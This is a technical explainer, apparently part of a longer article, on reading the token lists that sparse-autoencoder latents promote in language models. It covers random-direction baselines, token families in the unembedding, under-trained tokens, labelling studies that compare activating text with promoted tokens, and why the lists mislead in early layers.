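The top tokens on latent 89's dashboard are pairs of capital letters with a leading space, but the method gave the latent a high enrichment score for the whole set of capitalised tokens, and the histogram showed that it promotes many of them. The text on which it is active also suggests that it helps predict capitalised words of any length. Latent 5382 had the highest enrichment score of all, for "-ing" verbs. The tagger had wrongly included "Viking", "Ring" and "String" in that set, but the latent doesn't promote them, so its token scores are more accurate than the tagger's labels for these words.

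Latent 2896 scored highly for boys' names and not for girls' names, but it promotes a broader group of male terms. Its top tokens also include "Mr", its ten most suppressed tokens are strongly associated with women, and it is often active on punctuation that follows "he" or "his". Boys' names scored highly because they are part of this group, and the method can only choose among the sets in its library. Latent 18006 shows a related problem. It scored highly for both past participles and past-tense verbs, but these sets overlap because many English verbs use the same word for both.

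Latent 2896 is also unusual because both ends of its list make sense. Bloom and Lin note that the suppressed tokens are usually uninterpretable, as they are for latent 6649. When a latent has a long tail on the high side, its outliers are there, and its bottom ten are just the tokens that happen to fall lowest on an ordinary bell curve.

### The top ten of a random direction

Some token has to rank first in every list. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 50,257 would average about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the tenth highest about 3.5. For the 256,000 tokens of a Gemma model, the figures are about 4.6 and 4.0. We should therefore expect a top token about four standard deviations above the mean even from a direction with no meaning, but a score of eight standard deviations would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

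The expected maximum also grows with the number of latents someone looks through. The Llama 3.1 8B dictionary has about 4.2 billion scores, and the highest of that many independent draws would be around 6.3 standard deviations above the mean.

This baseline covers the size of the scores. It would also suggest that a random direction gives a list of ten unrelated tokens, but the scores are not independent. Take a random vector $d$ whose $n$ entries are independent, with mean zero and variance $1/n$. If $w_t$ is the unembedding row of token $t$, then

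$$\mathrm{Cov}(s_t, s_v) = \frac{w_t \cdot w_v}{n} \qquad \mathrm{Corr}(s_t, s_v) = \frac{w_t \cdot w_v}{\lVert w_t\rVert\,\lVert w_v\rVert}$$

so the correlation between two tokens' scores is the cosine of the angle between their rows. If the rows for "Bug" and "bug" have a cosine of 0.5, and "bug" happens to come top with a score of 4.2 standard deviations, then the expected score of "Bug" is 2.1. Its chance of being in the top ten as well is about 1 in 20, compared with 1 in 5,000 for an unrelated token. Most common words have several such variants, so a random direction that happens to favour one spelling will often bring others with it.

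In Geva and colleagues' 2022 study, annotators found different kinds of patterns in the token lists of random vectors than in those of real ones. In the Wikipedia model, they found no semantic or syntactic patterns for random vectors, so any patterns they did find were groups of names. In GPT-2, they assigned 4% of the random vectors' top tokens to a semantic concept, compared with 24.9% for the real vectors. A shared meaning among the tokens is therefore better evidence than a shared form that a list is not due to chance.

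### Why tokens move in families

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, examined what unembedding rows have in common by training a sparse autoencoder on the rows themselves. It writes each row as

$$w_t = \mu + \sum_j z_{t,j}\, g_j + r_t$$

where $\mu$ is the mean row, the $g_j$ are directions shared by many tokens, $z_{t,j}$ is how much of direction $j$ the row of token $t$ contains, and $r_t$ is whatever remains. For Qwen3.5-2B, the dictionary has 65,536 shared directions, and each row uses at most 256. He and colleagues use this to break down the scores of hidden states, but the same algebra applies to a decoder vector $d$ (with any gain folded into the rows):

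$$s_t = \mu \cdot d + \sum_j z_{t,j}\,(g_j \cdot d) + r_t \cdot d$$

The first term is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If $d$ points along one of the shared directions, each token's score rises in proportion to how much of that direction its row contains. A latent can't easily promote "mosquito" alone, because the row for "mosquito" shares a direction with the rows for "flea", "malaria" and the Chinese and Vietnamese words for mosquito. The rows for "defect", "flaw" and "fault" share another direction. Several directions reflect only a token's form, such as a single capital letter with a leading space.

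Spelling is usually the strongest connection between the tokens in a list. In one experiment, He and colleagues subtracted the row for "insect" from the row for "bug" and ranked all other tokens by their cosine with the result. The top seven were all variants of "bug", with cosines of up to 0.49. Two unrelated directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Words that would identify the software sense, such as "debug" and "glitch", ranked lower, with cosines about half the highest. When they subtracted the row for "error" instead, the top 30 were all variants and translations of the two words. So five spellings of "dashboard" in a token list, as Neuronpedia shows for the Gemma 2 9B latent, are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

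An experiment with profanity shows how far such a family extends beyond the tokens used to find it. He and colleagues used five swear words to pick shared directions, then subtracted those directions from the vector that enters the unembedding. They tested other swear words, each paired with an alternative next token. In all 23 cases where Qwen3.5-2B had scored the swear word above the alternative, the subtraction reversed the order. Lowering only the scores of the five original words changed none of these cases, as expected, because the test used different words. The learned directions aren't essential to the effect, since subtracting the average of the five words' unembedding rows worked better in two other Qwen models.

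Which tokens belong to a family also depends on the random seed. When He and colleagues retrained the dictionary with different seeds, the groups of tokens on the same side of a comparison had only 21% to 24% of their combined tokens in common. The quality of the reconstruction also varies between models. Replacing the unembedding with the rebuilt rows left the top token unchanged 89% of the time in Qwen3.5-2B, but 33% of the time in Gemma 4 E2B.

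Some families of tokens are prominent enough to find without any training. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) applied singular value decomposition to several unembedding matrices. This finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. In Gemma 2 2B, the top tokens for the most amplified direction are spellings with the long s of old printed books, such as "itſelf". The matrix amplifies this direction 3.8 times as much as the next, though part of the amplification may come from a score common to all tokens, because Miyashita didn't subtract the mean row first. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the lists whose top tokens are most similar to one another consist of Korean characters. A decoder vector that leans slightly towards one of these directions for any reason could have a very tidy list of archaic spellings or Korean characters.

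### Rare tokens and long rows

Some tokens turn up in lists because the model hardly ever saw them in training. Developers usually build a tokenizer before they train the model, often on different text. The standard method repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces and keeps the intermediate results, which may never occur on their own. GPT-2's token " TheNitrome", for example, is left over from the username " TheNitromeFan". In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched many models for such tokens by identifying unusual embeddings and then testing whether the model could be made to repeat the token. They typically confirmed 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained.

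The output rows of under-trained tokens tend to point in a similar direction. Each training step lowers the scores of tokens that are not the right answer, so the score of a token that is never the right answer is only ever lowered. Land and Bartolo explain that this moves all such rows away from the average output vector together. A latent whose decoder vector has some component along their common direction will raise or lower the scores of all these tokens at once. Land and Bartolo confirmed 49 under-trained tokens in GPT-2 medium, more than enough to fill a top-ten list.

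High kurtosis doesn't show that a list reflects a real concept, because fifty leftover fragments that rise together affect kurtosis in the same way as fifty related verbs. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) searched near each neuron's weight vector for directions with high kurtosis. The search often ended at under-trained tokens whose rows had extreme lengths, so they had to exclude known tokens of this kind beforehand.

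Some of the word fragments in these lists can be meaningful. *SV-Detect* (2026) projected vectors that separate AI-generated from human text in GPT-Neo 2.7B, and the lists include "ermanent" and "ebted". These look like the ends of "permanent" and "indebted", and a model may need such pieces to finish a word it has begun. *SV-Detect* warns that readings from a single layer are noisy. It also passes each vector through the model's complete final LayerNorm, so the bias described in the previous section may contribute to the patterns that recur across the model's layers.

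A long row makes even a well-trained token more likely to appear in a list by chance. Under a random direction, the standard deviation of a token's score is proportional to the length of its row. In GPT-2, a token whose row is twice as long as the others has about a 1 in 25 chance of reaching the top ten, instead of 1 in 5,000, and the same chance of reaching the bottom ten. A token that appears at the top of some unrelated lists and at the bottom of others may therefore just have a long row, whereas a bias favours the same tokens every time.

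Dividing each score by the length of the token's row turns the dot product into a cosine, up to a constant, and removes this advantage. Suppose we add a sixth token to the five-token model, with the row $(3, 3, 12)$. For the decoder vector $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, its score is 4.2, well above the 2.2 of "dog". Its cosine is only 0.33, compared with 0.98 for "dog", because most of the row's length comes from the third coordinate, where the decoder vector is zero. The dot product is the right choice for measuring the direct effect on the logits, because the model computes it, but the cosine is better for finding the token whose row is closest in direction to the decoder vector.

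*Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* describes a problem with ranking tokens by cosine, which its author found in earlier work on GPT-3's token embeddings. Roughly the same 100 tokens came top whatever the vector was, and these were the tokens closest to the average embedding. For SAE latents in Gemma 2B, the post therefore divides each token's cosine distance from the latent by its cosine distance from the average embedding. This worked fairly well but often required adjusting the settings for each latent. A simpler option to try is subtracting the mean row from every row before taking cosines.

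### A control for coherent lists

To find out how much of a list's coherence comes from the unembedding, researchers can put random vectors through it with the same normalisation and excluded tokens. Annotators, human or otherwise, should then rate real and random lists of equal length without knowing which is which. Geva and colleagues matched their random vectors to the mean and standard deviation of the real ones. Matching the covariance as well would be stricter, since real decoder vectors may favour some directions of the residual stream, including ones that the unembedding amplifies.

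An untrained model is a weaker control. Avrahamy and colleagues tracked the MLP neurons of OLMo 2 7B through training and found that their typical kurtosis starts at the bell-curve value and rises sharply early on. Training also changes the unembedding, so the rise alone doesn't show that the neurons have become more specific. Comparing layers is more informative because they all use the same unembedding. Kurtosis is highest in the middle and final layers, which must reflect a difference in the neurons themselves.

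Random vectors would also show how high a token set enrichment score can get by chance, which Bloom and Lin did not work out. They noticed that some sets generally had higher scores than others. Correlated unembedding rows would produce this pattern, since a random direction moves a family of tokens up or down together. Simulating chance by shuffling the tokens would break up these families and make ordinary scores look remarkable.

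A latent may still be meaningful even if its token list does no better than chance. The share of coherent lists varies by layer, and some latents whose lists look random under direct projection get readable ones under Query Lens, which takes later layers into account.

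## When do the promoted tokens match the text that activates the latent?

SAE training doesn't reward a match between a latent's promoted tokens and the text that activates it, and a latent can be useful to the model whether or not the two share a subject. Dashboards print the tokens next to the activating examples, and readers tend to expect them to match.

### The one-layer case

The comparison is easiest to interpret in the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, because indirect effects can't explain a mismatch there.

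The tokens that the Arabic latent promotes closely match the text that activates it. Ablations support this match, showing that the latent helped the model predict Arabic script both where it was strongly active and where it was about half as active. The only tokens it made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

Another latent is active on DNA sequences, which appear in text as long strings of the capital letters A, T, C and G. All its top promoted tokens are combinations of those letters, such as "AGT" and "GCC". It is also active on the apostrophe and hyphen in "5'-TCT", a notation that introduces a DNA sequence. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting the DNA that follows these two characters. The promoted tokens therefore explain the latent's activity here better than the characters themselves do.

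Bricken and colleagues picked these latents because they are easy to analyse. For a broader view, they had Anthropic's model Claude write a label for each latent from its activating examples alone. A language model then used the label to predict whether the latent would promote each of a set of tokens, half from the top of the latent's list and half random. Average accuracy was 74% for latents and 58% for neurons in the model being studied, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who knew about half the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 74%. So the text that activates a latent helps predict its promoted tokens, but it leaves a good deal of the list unexplained, even in a model with no later layers.

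### Text that continues in kind

Arabic letters usually come before more Arabic letters, and DNA before more DNA. A latent that detects one kind of text and promotes the same kind therefore helps predict the next token, and one description fits both the text that activates it and the tokens it promotes.

Some of these latents can keep themselves active while the model generates text. Bricken and colleagues describe one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. It promotes tokens such as "Qg" and "zA", and if the model generates one of these, the latent is active again at the next position. They also found pairs of latents that alternate. In one pair, one latent is active on words in capitals and the other on underscores, and together they help the model produce variable names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. Each latent promotes tokens unlike those that activate it, although both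 sets of tokens belong to the same kind of text.

The promoted tokens can also match the activating text because of a fixed phrase. One latent in a larger dictionary predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". Its promoted token appears in its activating passages, one position after the token on which the latent activates.

### One position apart

The residual stream at each position produces the logits for the next token. Dashboards usually highlight the token on which a latent is active, so the token to compare with the promoted list is the one after the highlight.

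One latent that Bricken and colleagues found is most active on the word "the" in mathematical text. It promotes nouns like "denominator" and adjectives like "latter". It is also active on "special" and "this", which makes sense because a noun phrase can continue after those words too. Someone who looked only at the highlighted tokens might label it "the word 'the' in mathematics", someone who looked only at the promoted tokens might label it "mathematical nouns", and both would be correct. In a larger dictionary, the latent splits by subject. The version for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and the version for algebra and topology promotes "quotient" and "subgroup".

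A latent's promoted tokens can even be the opposite of what activates it. The one-layer model has a base64 latent that is active on single digits, but its scores for digits are much lower than those of a similar latent that is active on letters. This is probably because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a lone digit is a sign that the next token won't be a digit.

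A list of top tokens can also fail to match the text because the latent promotes fewer tokens than the list holds. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that is active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and that promotes the full stop that comes next. They compared it with its closest counterpart in a second model, which differed from the first only in its random starting weights. The two latents' activity had a correlation of 0.98, but their token scores were negatively correlated. Only the full stop had a high score in both models. Every other token's score was in the range that the team attributes to interference from other latents, so the other nine places in a top-ten list would go to tokens that have nothing to do with citations. The pattern is milder for the Arabic latent, which has correlations with its counterpart of 0.91 for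 activity and 0.23 for token scores.

A simple calculation takes care of both the shift and the noise. At each position $j$, Bricken and colleagues multiply a latent's activity by its score for the token that actually comes next. If we add up these products and divide by the total activity, we get the average score of the tokens that follow the latent:

$$M_i = \frac{\sum_j f_i(x_j)\, s_i(t_{j+1})}{\sum_j f_i(x_j)}$$

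Here $s_i(t_{j+1})$ is latent $i$'s score for the token at position $j+1$. Suppose the latent from the five-token model, without the gain, has activity 4 on "not", 2 on "ing" and 1 on "the", and the next tokens are "dog", "cat" and "cat". Then $M_i$ is $(4 \times 2.2 + 2 \times 2.0 + 1 \times 2.0)/7$, or about 2.1. If all five tokens are equally common, the average score of a next token is 0.32, so this latent promotes what comes next. If we mistakenly use the highlighted tokens themselves, the result is −1.3, and the latent appears to suppress the text that activates it.

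A high $M_i$ shows that the list of promoted tokens is related to the text, but it doesn't prove that the latent caused the model to expect those tokens. Other parts of the model may have made them likely already.

### One latent with two subjects

In the examples so far, the text and the tokens at least belong to the same field. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but promotes the concept of war. The text and the tokens are each puzzling alone, but together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

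The blog version of the paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, lists the tokens for a similar case in Gemma 2 2B. Latent 5635 in an SAE for the MLP block of layer 19 is most active on "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening". The tokens it promotes are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". According to the post, the latent helps with phrases such as "election year" and "inauguration day". This is plausible, and $M_i$ would be a good way to check it, since words like "day" and "year" should often follow the tokens that activate the latent.

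### Testing descriptions from both sides

To find out how often the promoted tokens match the text that activates a latent, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three ways of describing a latent. In each, a language model (GPT-4o mini) writes the description, and only the evidence it is given differs.

MaxAct uses the passages that activate the latent most strongly. VocabProj gives the describing model the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in the vocabulary projection. TokenChange runs the language model on 32 random snippets of text with and without the latent fixed at a high value, and averages the change in each token's logit. It gives the describing model the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest. TokenChange therefore includes effects that pass through later layers, which VocabProj leaves out.

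The researchers then test each description in two ways. In the input test, another language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The researchers take the latent's highest activation in each sentence, and the description passes if the average is higher for the sentences that should activate the latent.

For the output test, they amplify the latent while the model continues three short openings, such as "I think". They repeat this with two other latents chosen at random. GPT-4o mini, again the judge, is given the description and the three sets of text, and picks out the set produced by amplifying the original latent. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

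The study covers 4,160 latents in Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 in Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 in GPT-2 small, from SAEs for the residual stream and the MLP blocks. It also covers 2,560 ordinary MLP neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell below shows the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test. Most margins of error are between 2 and 3 points.

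| Units | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | All three, raw evidence | All three, descriptions joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 | 57.7 / 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 31.6 / 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 28.5 / 75.4 |
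| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 56.4 / 49.6 | 20.2 / 48.2 | 25.4 / 53.1 | 62.7 / 51.6 | 39.1 / 55.5 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.4 / 44.1 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 42.4 / 46.9 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 39.7 / 34.0 | 6.3 / 38.3 | 6.1 / 36.5 | 50.2 / 37.1 | 24.4 / 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MLP neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

VocabProj's input score is the best available measure of how often promoted tokens match activating text. A description passes only if someone given only the token list can write text that activates the latent. MaxAct's score is the fair baseline, because even descriptions based on activating text often fail. VocabProj does almost as well as MaxAct on Gemma's residual stream but much worse on MLP latents, scoring 20.9% against MaxAct's 50.4% in Gemma and 6.3% against 39.7% in GPT-2.

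The promoted tokens are much more informative about the activating text for residual-stream latents than for MLP latents. This may be because the residual stream still carries information about the text so far, while an MLP block's output contains only what that block adds. Results also differ greatly between models. In the residual streams of Llama and GPT-2, VocabProj succeeds only a little more than half as often as MaxAct.

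The neurons' much higher input scores don't mean they are easier to describe. An SAE latent is inactive on most text, and if it is inactive on all ten sentences, both averages are zero and the description fails. A neuron nearly always has some activity, so even a useless description would pass about half the time.

The input test is also lenient because it counts activity anywhere in a sentence. It doesn't distinguish a latent that is active on "denominator" from one that is active on the "the" before it, so it can count a mismatch of one position as agreement.

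On the output test, VocabProj beats MaxAct by 7 points for Gemma's residual stream and by 9 for the Llama neurons, but trails it by 8 for Llama's residual stream. Several of the other differences are within the margin of error. These figures don't fully support Gur-Arieh and colleagues' conclusion that VocabProj and TokenChange beat MaxAct for all models and types of latent. VocabProj also scores lower on the output test in early layers than in later ones.

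Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output scores are noisy. Half of the text for each latent comes from pushing its activation below zero, which never happens in normal use, and that text may have no connection to the description. The descriptions also depend on the wording of the prompt. Still, human ratings were similar to the automated results. Six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma latents and preferred MaxAct for what activates a latent and VocabProj for what it does to the output, although VocabProj did slightly worse on the output side than the automated test had suggested.

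In a small trial, projecting the encoder vector instead of the decoder vector did not improve results on the input test, even though the encoder vector determines when the latent is active. Descriptions based on the decoder vector passed for 27% of 64 Llama latents, compared with 14% for the encoder vector. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence that the decoder vector is better, but the trial gives no sign that the encoder vector would close the gap with MaxAct.

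### What combining the evidence adds

Descriptions that draw on all three methods do best overall. For Gemma's residual stream, giving the describing model all the raw evidence raises the input score from MaxAct's 56.6% to 66.6%. Joining the three finished descriptions raises the output score from VocabProj's 56.5% to 66.9%.

MaxAct and VocabProj together reach 66.9% on the input test, so the gain there doesn't depend on TokenChange. On the output test, the same pair gets only 52.0%, which is lower than VocabProj by itself, possibly because the describing model relies mostly on the passages when it has both passages and tokens. VocabProj and TokenChange without any passages get 63.0% on that test.

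Promoted tokens help to predict what activates a latent even when the description already draws on activating passages. One possible explanation is that each source supplies information the other lacks, as with "election" and "year". Another is that adding promoted tokens makes the description longer. The prompt for the input test tells Gemini to use the words in the description, so a longer description puts more words into the test sentences, and only one of those words has to activate the latent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why raw evidence does better on the input test and joined descriptions do better on the output test.

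### A hundred latents compared by hand

Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined how a latent's two descriptions are related, which pass rates don't measure. They read the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma 2 2B latents, half from the residual stream and half from MLP blocks, and sorted the pairs into four groups.

| Relation | Share | Text that activates the latent | Promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
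| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, such as horror and fantasy | Genres of storytelling, especially horror and suspense |
| Composition | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks and months |
| Abstraction | 23% | Bird species and wildlife | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different | 13% | Notable places, organisations or events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalisation |

In the composition group, the activating text and the promoted tokens are about different things that make sense together. In the abstraction group, the promoted tokens express a broader concept than the activating text. The boundaries are a matter of judgement, and the bird latent could just as well count as similar. The text and the tokens share a subject in the similar and abstraction groups, which together make up 64% of the latents.

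That figure is almost certainly too high for latents in general, because the comparison included only descriptions that had passed both the input test and the output test. A VocabProj description passes the input test only if it leads to text that activates the latent, so this rule excludes many latents whose promoted tokens are unrelated to the text that activates them. It also excludes a large part of the dictionary, since only about half of the residual-stream latents and a fifth of the MLP latents in Gemma have VocabProj descriptions that pass the input test.

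The example of a "different" latent is also ambiguous, because its MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions may both be poor. The MaxAct description is so vague that it could apply to many latents. The VocabProj description is a long sentence about identity and themes in literature and philosophy, but TokenChange's description of the same latent mentions the term "general". The describing model may have inferred an elaborate theme from a few forms of one word. If so, the text that activates the latent and the tokens it promotes could still be related.

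### Reviving dead latents

If promoted tokens resemble the text that activates a latent, we should be able to use them to find such text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried this on 1,850 Gemma 2 2B latents that Neuronpedia lists as "dead", meaning that nothing in its sample of text activates them. In some of the SAEs, up to 29% of latents are dead.

For each latent, one experiment used the tokens from VocabProj and TokenChange, including those at the suppressed end. Gemini wrote 150 sentences based on the descriptions, and another 1,450 short sequences combined the tokens at random. A latent counted as revived if any of these prompts activated it, which happened for 62% of the residual-stream latents and 9.1% of the MLP latents.

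One revived latent, in layer 23, promotes tokens about games and players. A line about player agency and branching narratives activated it, and amplifying it made the model write about games. For this latent, the promoted tokens correctly indicated both the activating text and the effect on the output, although no activating example was known beforehand.

Most revivals were less informative, because in 73% of them the successful prompt was just the marker that begins a text and one token from the lists. This suggests that many residual-stream latents are active on the tokens they promote or suppress. But each latent had about 1,600 chances to activate, any activity counted, and a lone token without context is an unusual input. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't report a comparison with random tokens from the vocabulary, so we can't tell how much of the 62% is due to the lists.

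The difference between the two types of latent is more reliable, because both types went through the same procedure. It also agrees with the input test, where promoted tokens matched activating text much more often for residual-stream latents.

### Token lists in automated labelling

Most people encounter latents through short labels that a language model writes, usually based on text that activates the latent. Lists of promoted tokens are an attractive addition because they take little computation to produce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that describing all of Gemma 2 2B's MLP neurons from activating text takes about 140 times as much computation as describing them from vocabulary projections, even with a small sample of text.

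In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released an open-source labelling pipeline that can use both the activating text and the promoted tokens. The labelling model, Llama 3 70B, reads passages with markers around the activating tokens. Researchers can also give it the latent's top promoted tokens and have it reason step by step, finding patterns in the text and listing the promoted tokens before it writes a label.

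The list of promoted tokens made a clear difference to the label for a layer-4 latent in a Pythia model. The latent activated on function words and punctuation marks, and the labelling model found no useful pattern in them or in the words before them. The top promoted tokens were " her", " she", " herself" and seven more forms of the same pronouns. Given these tokens, the model revised its label to pronouns for a female subject. The new label fits the activating text, since a pronoun might follow a function word or punctuation mark.

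EleutherAI distinguishes between input features, whose activating text has a clear pattern, and output features, whose effect on the model's predictions has a clear pattern. It warns that the distinction isn't sharp, because a latent with an obvious input pattern may also have important effects that the labelling model can't detect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* gives each latent an input score and an output score.

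Across many latents, the extra information didn't significantly improve EleutherAI's scores. The labelling model tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels. However, the scores measure only how well a label helps another model recognise activating text. "Promotes female pronouns" is a good description of the Pythia latent, but to use that label, a scoring model would need to predict where a pronoun is likely to come next. EleutherAI makes this point and concludes that such labels need a causal test.

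Gur-Arieh and colleagues got better input scores by adding token lists. In their test, a model has to write text that activates the latent, whereas in EleutherAI's it has to recognise such text among other passages. Extra words make it easier to write something that activates the latent, but they can make it harder to decide which passages activate it.

### Reading a mismatch

If a latent's label is about elections but its promoted tokens are days and months, the latent may have two roles, the label may be wrong, or the token list may be uninformative.

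The tokens right after the highlighted ones are a sensible first check, because reading them takes no extra computation. If days and months often appear there, the latent has a single function that needs a two-part description, such as "after the name of an event, promotes units of time". With more text, $M_i$ quantifies the same check. A low value is harder to interpret, since a latent may promote a word that is plausible at many positions but appears at only a few.

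If the next tokens don't explain the mismatch, the label may be wrong. Labels are often based on the few passages where the latent is most active. EleutherAI found that such labels are too narrow and did worse than labels based on passages from the whole range of activity. For example, a latent labeled "elections" might turn out to be active on all scheduled events, which would fit its promoted tokens much better. However, a low score doesn't prove that the label is bad, because the latent itself may not be interpretable. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that scoring a latent through a written explanation makes these two cases difficult to separate.

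The token list may be unreliable too. If its tokens are no more coherent than those of a random direction, the list has no pattern to compare with the text. This is likely in early layers, and it can happen in any layer if the latent represents something that no token names. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of latents that track a token's position in the text. Such a latent could activate on the first few tokens of every passage, which is a clear pattern, but its top ten tokens would still look random.

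## Why are the lists weak or misleading for latents in early layers?

The vocabulary projection skips every layer after the latent's own, which means 36 layers for a latent in layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test, token lists did worse in early layers than in later ones. There are three causes. Many early latents mainly supply information to later layers, so their direct effect on the logits is incidental. Others do affect the next token, but later layers convert their output into different directions before the unembedding. If the model has tied embeddings, the list may show the current input token rather than a predicted one.

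Of the three causes, tied embeddings are the most likely to mislead people because they produce tidy lists, while the other two tend to produce lists that look random.

### Latents that mainly serve later layers

To predict the word after "bank", a model has to determine whether the text is about money or a river. An early latent might help by marking that the previous token was "river". Later blocks can use this mark even if the latent's decoder vector has almost no overlap with any row of the unembedding, in which case the latent's top tokens mean little.

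In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared early and late latents by ablation. They chose latents whose decoder vectors are close to the embedding of a single token, subtracted each latent's contribution where it was active, and measured the change in that token's final logit. In Gemma 2 2B, with the Gemma Scope SAEs, ablation lowered the token's logit by 0.02 on average in the first quarter of the layers and by 0.26 in the last quarter. A drop of 0.02 reduces a token's odds against an unaffected token by only 2%.

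Removing latents in the first quarter of the layers disrupted later layers about seven times as much as removing latents in the last quarter. This ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares total disruption across all later layers. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has more than 20 layers after it, and a layer in the last quarter has two or three. The change in the token's logit is more informative. Each of these early latents points clearly towards one token, but removing the latent hardly changes that token's logit.

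### Directions that later layers convert

Suppose an early latent in the five-token model has the decoder vector $(0, 0, 1)$. Ignoring the gain, its top tokens are "the", with a score of 3, and "ing", with a score of 1. Now suppose a later MLP block moves the value in the stream's third entry to the second. The latent's contribution then reaches the unembedding as $(0, 1, 0)$, which gives "dog" a score of 2, "cat" 1 and "the" 0. The model uses this latent to predict "dog", even though "dog" scores zero in the latent's vocabulary projection.

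The conversion is an indirect effect. But this latent stands for a token, unlike the one that marks "river", and we could get a sensible list by applying the same conversion to its decoder vector.

The best-known evidence that something like this happens in real models comes from the tuned lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) as a replacement for the logit lens. For each layer $\ell$, it inserts a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, together known as a translator, before the model's final steps:

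$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts only the translator, not the model, to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and those the model produces after its last layer. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The vector $b_\ell$ accounts for what the skipped layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix $A_\ell$ accounts for directions whose role at layer $\ell$ differs from their role after the last layer.

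On a sample text, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo 2.7B before layer 21, but the tuned lens did. The logit lens also consistently favoured some tokens over others. Its token probabilities, averaged over a body of text, differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had a much smaller bias.

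Early activations already contain a good deal of information about the final prediction. A linear map trained for each layer can extract it, but the unembedding alone is the wrong map. The right map changes gradually with depth. In Pythia 12B, a map trained on one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers, and it worked less well on layers whose activations varied in less similar ways.

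This doesn't prove that every early direction stands for some token. The translator is trained only to match the model's output, so if "river" often leads to "bank", the matrix can map a "river" direction straight onto the row for "bank", even if the model takes several steps to get there. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that the tuned lens is designed to show what the model is likely to predict, not what it is computing, and that its learned maps may hide intermediate steps. Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens relies on the same directions as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found a rank correlation of 0.89 between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model's output. However, layer 18 is well past the middle of that model, and the test doesn't show whether a translator fitted to whole activations improves the list for a single latent.

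*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the top-ranked token in early layers is usually one of the ten most common tokens, and interprets this as the model making statistical guesses. But a lens translator that could extract little about the context would also do best by favouring common tokens, so the pattern may come from the lens as much as from the model.

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream at every layer of a Pythia model, so that the same latent could be active at any depth. Because activations in neighbouring layers are similar, they expected a latent that became active at one layer to stay active in later layers. Most latents were active at several layers over a large body of text, but usually at just one layer on any given token. For a single token, the variance in the layer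 at which a latent was active was only about 1% of the variance over all tokens.

Passing the activations through tuned-lens translators before the SAE changed the results little. If layers differed only by a fixed conversion of directions, this step should have made latents persist across many more layers. The information at each position probably also changes as attention brings in more context. The SAE's design may contribute too, because it keeps only the 32 most active latents at each layer, and a latent can drop out when others become more active.

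The change seems to be sharpest between layers 0 and 1. Cho and colleagues compared the decoder vectors of SAEs for neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small. They found no close match in layer 1 for 86.8% of the latents in layer 0, compared with 16.0% between layers 1 and 2. Two SAEs can differ just because they were trained separately, but that applies to every pair of layers. Cho and colleagues suggest that layer 0 represents the token's identity, before attention has moved information between positions.

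### The token the model has just read

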